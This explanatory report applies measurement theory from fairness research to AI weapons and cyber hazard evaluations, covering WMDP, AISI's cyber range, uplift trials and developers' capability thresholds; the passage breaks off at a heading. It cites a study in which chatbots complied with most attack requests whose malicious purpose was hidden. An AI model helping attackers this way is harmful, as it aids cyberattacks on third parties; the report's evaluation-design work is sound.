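# Applying the fairness field's measurement framework to weapons and cyber evaluations of AI

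## The fairness framework and the tests it is applied to

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, here through chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model's release. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Evaluators can't test the danger directly by giving the model to a would-be attacker, so they measure something related, such as the share of virology questions it answers correctly or how far it gets through a simulated company network, and infer the danger from that.

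Social scientists have long studied things they cannot measure directly, such as intelligence, political ideology and social class. Psychologists and political scientists therefore developed measurement theory, a set of methods for checking whether a score measures what its makers claim. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought these methods into algorithmic fairness, the study of automated decisions that treat people or groups unjustly. Hazard evaluators are in much the same position, because they cannot directly observe the quantity they care about and decisions depend on a substitute for it.

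### Constructs and their substitutes

A construct is an abstract quantity that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Examples include socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. An operationalization is the concrete procedure used to measure the construct, including the questions, records, formula and scoring rule that produce a number. The measurement model is the set of assumptions that links the two.

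Even a person's height, which anyone can see, needs such assumptions. Suppose someone measures a person many times with a ruler. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If a ruler's errors are random and center on zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height. This assumption can fail, as it does on dating websites, where people tend to overstate their height. Men do so more often and by more than women, so the errors don't cancel out, and they differ between the two groups. Researchers also have to define height before they measure it. The definition may or may not include shoes, and for someone who uses a wheelchair, standing height may be the wrong quantity.

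Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. The simplest approach uses income as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. If *s* is status, *i* is income and *î* is recorded income, the claim that *s* = *î* assumes both that status is the same thing as income (*s* = *i*) and that the records capture income without error (*i* = *î*). The first assumption fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system shows how the second can fail. It added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person submitted a claim, so two monthly paychecks of £1,000 could fall in one window and count as a £2,000 month. This cut the claimant's benefit even though their earnings had not changed.

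Jacobs and Wallach write that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its operationalization. Someone who treats a risk score as the risk itself has no reason to check whether the two differ. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms in the fairness literature to such mismatches, and argue that explicit testing would have revealed some of these harms in advance. Testing whether a model predicts its target well on fresh data, the usual check in machine learning, does not help much, because a model can accurately predict the wrong target.

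People also disagree about what some constructs mean. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk score carried the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the underlying reoffending rates differ between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach read the dispute as a disagreement about values, argued in mathematics, in which each side had measured its own idea of fairness. They ask evaluators to state plainly which meaning a test operationalizes, but not to settle such a dispute before measuring.

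### Reliability and the seven aspects of validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores measure the intended construct and support how people use them. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, drawn from political science, education and psychology. The table defines each aspect and gives an example from their paper.

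| Check | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does a repeat measurement give the same result if the construct has not changed? | A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 the next. |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible on inspection? | Income as a proxy for status passes: a chief executive comes out above a barista. |
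| Content validity | Does the test cover all relevant parts of the construct, nothing irrelevant, and combine them correctly? | COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes without arrests and includes false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other validated measures of the same construct? | A fifth-grade teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
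| Discriminant validity | Do the scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related? | A measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict relevant facts that played no part in computing them? | Height should predict weight to some extent. |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what researchers already believe about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, and a measure of status should reproduce that. |
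| Consequential validity | What does using the scores do in the world? | Schools that judged teachers by test-based scores pushed them to teach to the test. |

Content validity has three parts. Contestedness concerns whether people agree on what the construct means. A test has substantive validity if it draws on the right observations and no others, and structural validity if it combines them in the right way. For example, a test that covers every relevant skill might still mislead if it averages them when a person needs all of them at once.

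Convergent validity can mislead because two tests that share a flaw will agree with each other. COMPAS, for example, would probably agree with any other tool that also treats arrests as crimes. Agreement is evidence of validity only when there is some independent reason to trust the other measure.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree. A measure may do well on several of these checks and badly on another, and no statistic combines the results, so the conclusion has to be argued for. Validity also depends on how the measure is used. Income may be a tolerable guide to status in a national survey but a poor one among college students, some of whom have rich families and almost no earnings.

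### A worked case: cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give extra resources to patients with complex health problems. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial software to pick the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is a construct, which the software estimates through a series of substitutions. The programs assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software then uses costs, which are easier to measure than benefit, as a proxy for needs, and predicts a patient's future costs from past ones.

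In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product of this type. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients the software selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The cause was unequal access to care. A sick person who cannot easily see a doctor runs up few bills, and the software treated low bills as a sign of good health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later re-analysis, treats the case as a standard instance of label bias, meaning the fault lies in the quantity the software learned to predict. Better data or a better algorithm would have predicted costs more accurately without correcting that fault.

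Several of the checks would have missed the problem. The scores have face validity, because sick people do tend to cost more. Comparing them with scores from rival products that also used costs would probably have shown agreement. A reliability test could have missed it too, because the software could have given each patient the same wrong score every time.

The first problem is content validity, which can be checked without patient data. Costs reflect both health and access to care, while need reflects only health, so the proxy includes something outside the construct. Writing the assumption down could have revealed this before the software selected any patients. Checking discriminant validity requires the software's output. Given the large racial gaps in American health, an accurate measure of need might have been expected to favor Black patients, but the software's selections favored white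 patients. The most direct evidence came from a test of predictive validity. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' actual health, which the software had not used, and found that patients with equal scores were not equally healthy. The proxy also fails on consequential validity, because the programs steered care away from patients who already received less of it.

A diagnosis of this kind can help correct the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients. Together they repaired the operationalization by working out a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of a patient's active chronic conditions. The new target removed more than 80 percent of the bias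 on one measure.

### From psychological tests to generative AI

Most of these ideas predate 2021. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity in 1955, for psychologists whose tests had no agreed outcome to check against. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced convergent and discriminant validity, which require a test's results to agree with those of different methods of measuring the same trait and to differ from measures of other traits. In the 1980s Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of a test are part of its validity, a claim that other theorists dispute. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described the levels between a broad idea, such as democracy, and the scores that researchers assign.

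Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted Adcock and Collier's scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. Jacobs is among the coauthors, and the seven aspects of validity carry over from the earlier paper. The new part is a separation of four levels:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term.
2. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that the evaluator chooses from those meanings. It names the observable signs to look for and explains how they add up.
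3. The measurement instrument is the working procedure, such as a set of questions, instructions for human raters, or a scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

The framework's running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning." To systematize it, an evaluator might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease, and decide that the number of such patterns in a text measures how demeaning it is. The instrument could be a team of raters with written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts. Applying the instrument to a sample of a model's outputs produces the measurements. The choice of sample determines which population of outputs the results describe.

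Keeping the levels apart is useful because they go wrong in different ways, which different people are able to notice. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the definition is at fault. People with disabilities might object that it also leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational." If a programming error drops one pattern from the total, the fault is in the instrument, and an engineer will find it sooner than a sociologist. Wallach and colleagues call arguments about the definition conceptual and arguments about the instrument operational. They find that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, so that nobody outside the field can tell what the test's makers decided to measure. For example, people cite the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as measures of the same skill, mathematical reasoning, although MATH started from problem-solving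 ability and FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

Wallach and colleagues recommend using social scientists' procedure for building and questioning a test. They do not suggest giving AI models the tests that social scientists wrote for humans, and they warn against doing so naively. They also hold that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes of the decision, so tests about weapons would need strong evidence.

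### Kinds of hazard evaluation

Question sets are the simplest hazard evaluations. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, often multiple-choice, and counts the correct answers. A computer can grade the whole set, and anyone with access to the questions and the model can repeat the test.

Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out actions. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, describes how AISI moved from graded question-and-answer tests to these challenges, partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release and needs automated tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks, each labelled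 with the time a human expert would need. Experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Evaluators build them because even expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion requires chaining dozens of actions across many machines.

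Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other available resources. They compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites two designs in biology. In one, nonexperts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, 153 participants worked through several stages of a task in a real laboratory. The laboratory trial is harder to run than the written one but comes closer to measuring the ability that worries people.

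Developers connect these tests to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. A company typically describes a threshold in words, such as the point at which a model would give a novice substantial help toward building a weapon. Evaluators then run tests, and the company judges from the scores whether the model has reached that point. In measurement theory's terms, the threshold refers to a construct and the tests operationalize it, so the company's judgment depends on the assumptions that link the scores to the construct. Developers can also compare models with one another, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk report on a coding model, does with similarly capable open models. Such a comparison helps show what the release would add to what is already available,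 but not how dangerous any of the models is.

### WMDP and "The Last Ones"

The rest of this report uses two tests as examples, a question set and a cyber range, which differ widely in cost and realism.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, and the conference version reports 3,668. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* counts 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 in cybersecurity if the total is 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

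The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to pass through. In biology, an attacker starts with an idea, goes through a cycle of designing, building and testing an agent, and then releases it. In chemistry, the stages are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment. Cybersecurity has four stages: reconnaissance; finding a weakness and preparing an exploit; breaking in; and keeping control afterwards. The writers particularly emphasize finding weaknesses and writing exploits, which they regard as often the hardest part of an attack.

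A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about proxies for that knowledge, which is why "proxy" is in the benchmark's name. Each question covers a precursor, a neighbor or a component of the hazardous material. A precursor comes earlier on the same path of research, a neighbor is a related but less sensitive topic, and a component is one part of a larger whole, such as the trigger mechanism of a piece of malware. Experts flagged questions they judged too sensitive, and the writers removed them.

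To score a model, the evaluator shows it each question without worked examples and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable, so guessing earns 25 percent. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions, also presents them as a test of knowledge and not of the ability to make a weapon. WMDP's makers also wanted it to measure "unlearning," the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model, and a public, automatic test suits that purpose better than a realistic one.

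"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that AISI built to simulate an attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the objective more narrowly, as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to break into machines, steal credentials, move between hosts and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software.

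The model works as an agent, alternating between reasoning and action, and has a standard set of penetration-testing software. It can use up to 100 million tokens on one attempt, 40 times the cap in AISI's suite of shorter tasks. The simulated attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Evaluators run several independent attempts and record how many steps each one completes, so a model can earn partial credit without finishing the attack.

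## Defining what a hazard evaluation should measure

Before writing questions or building a simulated network, an evaluator has to choose a systematized concept, the explicit definition that the test will use. Hazard evaluations usually start from the term "dangerous capability," which people use for at least four different quantities:

- the knowledge a model holds, such as the facts about biology and hacking that WMDP tests
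- the tasks a model can complete by itself, such as the steps of the attack in "The Last Ones"
- uplift, or how much better a particular person does with the model than with some other set of resources
- the probability that someone actually uses the model to cause harm

An evaluator can measure the first two by testing the model alone. Uplift also depends on the person, and on what that person would have used instead. For one person attempting one task, it is

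$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the baseline})$$

where the baseline is whatever the person has without the model. A very knowledgeable model gives almost no uplift if the person could have found the same facts in a textbook. A model that can't finish the task alone may still give a lot, if it gets the person past the one step where they would have given up.

The probability of harm also depends on how many people try, what materials they can get, and whether anyone stops them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier to making biological weapons, though not an absolute one. A new model can score higher on the first three quantities without lowering that barrier.

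### Four answers for one model

Meta's Code World Model, a coding model whose weights anyone can download, shows how much the answers can differ. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, it answered 63.6 percent of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. By the first meaning, it has a fair amount of hazardous knowledge.

The model did worse at tasks. It solved ten of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems from professional competitions. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Meta then tested the model on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for penetration testers. It fully compromised none of them, even though the evaluators told it what kinds of weakness each machine had and, when it failed a step, gave it the correct result so it could continue.

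Three other open models took the same tests. Of the four, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the WMDP questions and lowest on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on the questions and highest on Cybench. Ranking the models by knowledge therefore gives a different order from ranking them by what they could do, though the gaps are small and the reversal may be partly chance.

Meta's assessment did not directly measure uplift, because it was automated and tested models rather than people using them. On harm, Meta judged that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from open models already in circulation, and it rated the risk "moderate." That judgment requires further assumptions about who would use the model and what they already have, which the scores don't provide.

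### What the current thresholds specify

The choice among these meanings matters in practice because companies attach commitments to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these commitments "if-then," and whether the "if" condition is met depends on how the threshold is worded.

The table compares the chemical and biological thresholds of three developers. It draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The entries for Meta follow the summary of Meta's scenarios in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

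| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Outcome and severity | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None given | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it, with potential for "catastrophic damages" | "Significantly help," undefined |
| Anthropic CB-2 (novel weapons) | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | The best AI models of 2023 | Design through deployment of a weapon that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
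| OpenAI High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat; "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Meaningful" assistance, undefined |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Existing tools, with 2021 as an example, under a general rule for all categories | A novel threat comparable to the most dangerous class of agents, or a regulated or novel threat made without human intervention | Enables the expert, or does the whole job |
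| Meta CB1 | People of low or moderate skill | None given | Spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons | None given |
| Meta CB2 | Highly skilled people | None given | Spread of high-impact biological weapons | None given |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern help for a novice with a known weapon, but OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. A model that could help a novice make an agent but not release it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

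The result also depends on the baseline year. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 measures everything that chatbots have added since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while comparing it with the best models of 2023 measures only what later models have added.

The hardest word to define is "significantly," or "meaningful" in OpenAI's version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Even a numerical threshold would be ambiguous without a choice of scale. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the chance doubles, but *U* is only 0.01 percentage points. A rise from 30 to 40 percent is a much smaller relative increase, but *U* is 10 percentage points.

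CB-2 is the most explicit of the six. Its footnotes describe the team, the baseline year and the scale of the damage, and it replaces "significantly" with a question experts could at least debate, whether the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of those specialists. The wording also contains the factual assumption that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. If the main barrier were materials or money, a model could replace the specialist without bringing the weapon much closer.

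OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds use another meaning of capability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. These definitions mostly describe tasks the model completes and don't mention a human attacker. The label "High" therefore refers to uplift in biology but largely to automation in cybersecurity. The AI Lab Watch commentary objects that a model might become dangerous by greatly strengthening human hackers before it can automate their work, and might still fall short of the threshold. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offense by the risk of enabling large attacks, including by "significantly lowering" barriers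 for attackers, which is closer to uplift and harm. Meta's first cyber scenario also concerns automation but describes the target in more detail, as a corporate-scale network with up-to-date software and multi-factor login.

Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may be out of date.

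### Cyber capability and cyber risk

The fourth meaning, probability of harm, is the one the public presumably cares about most, and the tests come least close to it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers often treat a model's success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk, when it is only part of the evidence. They borrow a standard division of risk assessment into three parts:

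1. Hazard identification names a concrete way an attacker could misuse a model.
2. Frequency analysis estimates how often attackers will do so. A benchmark helps here by showing how reliably the model performs the task. The rest depends on whether attackers adopt it, which in turn depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little skill to use and gets past existing defenses.
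3. Consequence analysis estimates the damage, given who the attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best evidence that the parts can diverge is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that also counts attacks saw a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service offering free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. They also cite an older argument that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of how convincing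 a model's emails are may measure the wrong skill. However, reports are an imperfect count of attacks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

Their case study concerns a modest hazard, attackers who use an ordinary chatbot as a technical assistant. They wrote 100 requests based on a public catalog of attackers' techniques and phrased them neutrally, as a real attacker might. In one, the user asked for help with a bug without mentioning the code's malicious purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 percent of the requests. Claude and GPT-4 gave correct answers a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time.

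Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger moderate, although those figures alone might make it seem high. The assistants sped up known techniques, but they did not allow attacks on a much larger scale, make new kinds of attack possible or enable a complete novice to carry out an attack from start to finish. The rating is a reasoned judgment about several factors, made without a formula for combining them or data on how often attackers succeeded with a chatbot's help. It is more useful as an example of what a risk assessment has to consider than as evidence that the risk was moderate.

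All three models are now old. By August 2026, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6-Sol as High in cybersecurity, and that month it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in newer work. The moderate rating doesn't apply to such models, because it depended on the absence of dramatic scaling, and High means removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. The argument behind the rating still applies, because even a Critical model causes harm only if someone directs it at a target or it acts without direction, and a capability test doesn't measure how often either will happen.

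Testing capabilities broadly may still be worthwhile as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, and a change in technology or circumstances could suddenly make an unlikely attack practical. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably omits important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They ask those who publish capability results either to assess the risk properly or to state that the results concern capability alone. Adding that statement would take one sentence and preserve the value of the early warning.

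### Definitions as choices about values

If one evaluator defines danger as help for novices and another defines it as help for expert teams, more testing will not settle which definition is right, because the evaluators disagree about values, as the two sides did in the COMPAS dispute. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such disagreements openly as questions of value, because the people most affected by the outcome have a harder time joining an argument conducted in formulas.

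Setting hazard thresholds involves several such choices about values. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyzes the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, with catastrophic risk as the construct and test results among the indicators. That version defined a catastrophe by figures such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh asks why the threshold should be there and not at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and who has the authority to set it. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in a higher threshold. Kasirzadeh proposes that international groups that include ethicists and economists as well as AI researchers work out the reasons for such numbers.

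Choosing the baseline also involves values. If a developer compares its model only with rivals' models, it can justify releasing a dangerous model because equally dangerous ones are already available. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question. When such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and one other officer is enough.

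Some arguments over a definition, though, are about facts rather than values. For example, biologists could provide evidence on whether expertise or materials are the main obstacle to a novel weapon. A written definition lets people see which of its parts need evidence and which need public debate.

### Keeping thresholds flexible

Companies have a reasonable objection to writing all this down. The threats are poorly understood and the models change every few months, so a precise threshold may soon be wrong. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that discretionary language in general may be a practical response to uncertainty, but that it limits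 what outsiders can hold a company to.

Anthropic's history suggests that a policy can specify what an evaluation should measure and still keep most of the flexibility to change the tasks. In 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy's autonomy test with others it thought better. The old policy was ambiguous about whether this also required changing the policy itself, and the company concluded from its first year that it needed more flexibility. But the test was still meant to measure whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so only the test's tasks needed to change.

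Definitions can change too, as long as people can see the change. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, had a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later Anthropic published a version that specified the first. In May it also revised CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, the earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams," and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. It seems to be more than that, since helping a team and replacing a world-leading specialist are different tests. Evaluators comparing verdicts from before and after the change would have to apply one definition to both sets of models.

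### A worked definition of novice biological uplift

A provisional definition might read as follows:

Novice biological uplift is how much access to a model with its safeguards switched off raises the probability that one person, with an undergraduate science degree and no specialist laboratory training, will produce, within a fixed time and budget, a known biological agent capable of killing thousands of people. With or without the model, the person has web search, textbooks and published papers, but no other generative AI.

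The actor resembles the one in CB-1, except that this definition leaves out groups. The baseline is close to OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021. An evaluator can approximate it by blocking AI tools for the comparison group, although the web has changed since then. Because the outcome stops at production, a result wouldn't cover releasing the agent or give the probability of an attack.

No one can ethically run this experiment, so the definition also needs indicators. The main one could be how often novices complete harmless laboratory tasks that require the same general skills. Experts could also grade novices' written plans for harmless projects, and evaluators could record how often novices work out why an experiment failed. Scores on a question set would count only as evidence of the model's knowledge.

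The definition must also state how the indicators combine. A person has to succeed at every stage of producing an agent. Suppose a novice with the model has a 90 percent chance of success at each of three stages and a 10 percent chance at the fourth. The average is 70 percent, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 7 percent, so reporting the average would badly overstate the danger.

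Before the test begins, the evaluator should also publish how large *U* must be to count as significant. If ten such people tried each year, a *U* of five percentage points would mean one more success every two years. Whoever sets the threshold should have to defend it in those terms.

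## Stating how a test score indicates danger

A definition of novice uplift doesn't tell anyone what to conclude when a model answers 80 percent of WMDP's questions correctly. For that, the evaluator has to write down a measurement model, the assumptions that link the score to the construct. The simplest one has the same form as the ruler example:

$$x = \theta + \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the score, *θ* is the ability, and *ε* is a random error that averages out over many measurements.

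This version hides two problems. Some errors don't average out: a model that refuses dangerous-sounding questions will refuse them again on the next run, and the score will be too low both times. The formula also leaves *θ* undefined. WMDP tests knowledge, while the evaluator wants to know about uplift. A more honest version is

$$x = \theta_{\text{knowledge}} + b + \epsilon$$

where *b* is bias, the part of the error that stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the test. A separate assumption then has to connect knowledge to uplift.

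Even the step from score to knowledge needs an assumption, because guessing earns points. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its expected score is

$$x = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

Meta's Code World Model scored 78.1 percent on WMDP's biology questions, which by this formula means it could answer about 71 percent of them without guessing. But a model can do better than guessing at random. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the biology questions, so a model with no knowledge of biology could score 42 percent by always choosing it. If Code World Model did that on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, the estimate falls from 71 percent to about 62 percent.

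*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also links knowledge to danger explicitly, by multiplying a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The formula is crude. It gives the same score to a model with 80 percent accuracy that complies half the time and a model with 40 percent accuracy that always complies, although 40 percent is not far above guessing. But because the assumption is explicit, readers can dispute it.

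### What low and high scores show

"The WMDP Benchmark" takes a low score as reassuring but doesn't take a high score as proof of danger. In effect, it treats knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for a model to give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 could give an attacker serious help, so the probability that any given model could do so is 10 percent before testing. On the test, 98 percent of the models that can help score high, as do 80 percent of those that can't.

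| Invented example | Score high | Score low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can give serious help | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Cannot | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 818 | 182 | 1,000 |
| Share that can help | 12% | 1% | 10% |

A high score raises the probability of serious help only from 10 to about 12 percent, while a low score reduces it to about 1 percent. The test is therefore useful almost entirely when the score is low.

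The answer also depends on the probability, before the test, that the model could help, which the test can't measure. If half of the models could help, a high score would raise that probability from 50 to 55 percent, and a low score would lower it to 9 percent. The same low score is less reassuring for a model that people already have good reason to worry about.

The reassurance depends on the assumption that only 2 percent of capable models score low. Li and colleagues offer some evidence for part of this assumption. While building the benchmark, they set aside 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on the public and withheld questions, before and after applying a method that removes hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets and fell on both after the removal. This suggests that the public questions are a fair guide to more sensitive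 knowledge, at least for two models from 2023 and multiple-choice questions by the same writers. The comparison doesn't test the further assumption that a model without the knowledge can't help, which might fail if the model can look up what it doesn't know on the web.

By contrast, finishing a cyber range such as "The Last Ones" is strong evidence of ability, because a model can't complete a 32-step attack by guessing. Failing is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may only have given the model poor tools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of models could take over a similar undefended network. If 60 percent of those finish the range, and 1 percent of the others finish by fluke, then finishing raises the probability that a model could take over such a network from 10 to 87 percent, while failing lowers it only to about 4 percent.

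### When almost every model scores high

Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers relied for some years on the argument that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores. But scores soon rose. Lab-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent scored by human experts with internet access.

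WMDP's biology questions were never very hard for language models. In the original paper, a small model with 7 billion parameters scored 65.5 percent, and a model with 34 billion scored 76.3 percent. The four open models in Meta's 2026 report scored between 78.1 and 86.4 percent.

Suppose that in the invented example 97 percent of the models that can't help score high, instead of 80 percent. Then 971 of the 1,000 models score high, and the probability that a high-scoring model can help is 10.1 percent, practically the same as before the test. Low scores become rarer and less informative. Only 29 models score low, and two of those can help, so even a low score leaves a probability of 7 percent.

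WMDP is still useful for its other purpose, checking whether developers have removed knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues lowered the smaller model's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to guessing, and WMDP can detect such a drop even though most models pass it. The chemistry and cybersecurity questions also still separate models to some extent. However, the benchmark has no agreed cutoff for a "low" score, so a developer with a middling result has to decide what it means.

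### How the Beam report argues from a middling score

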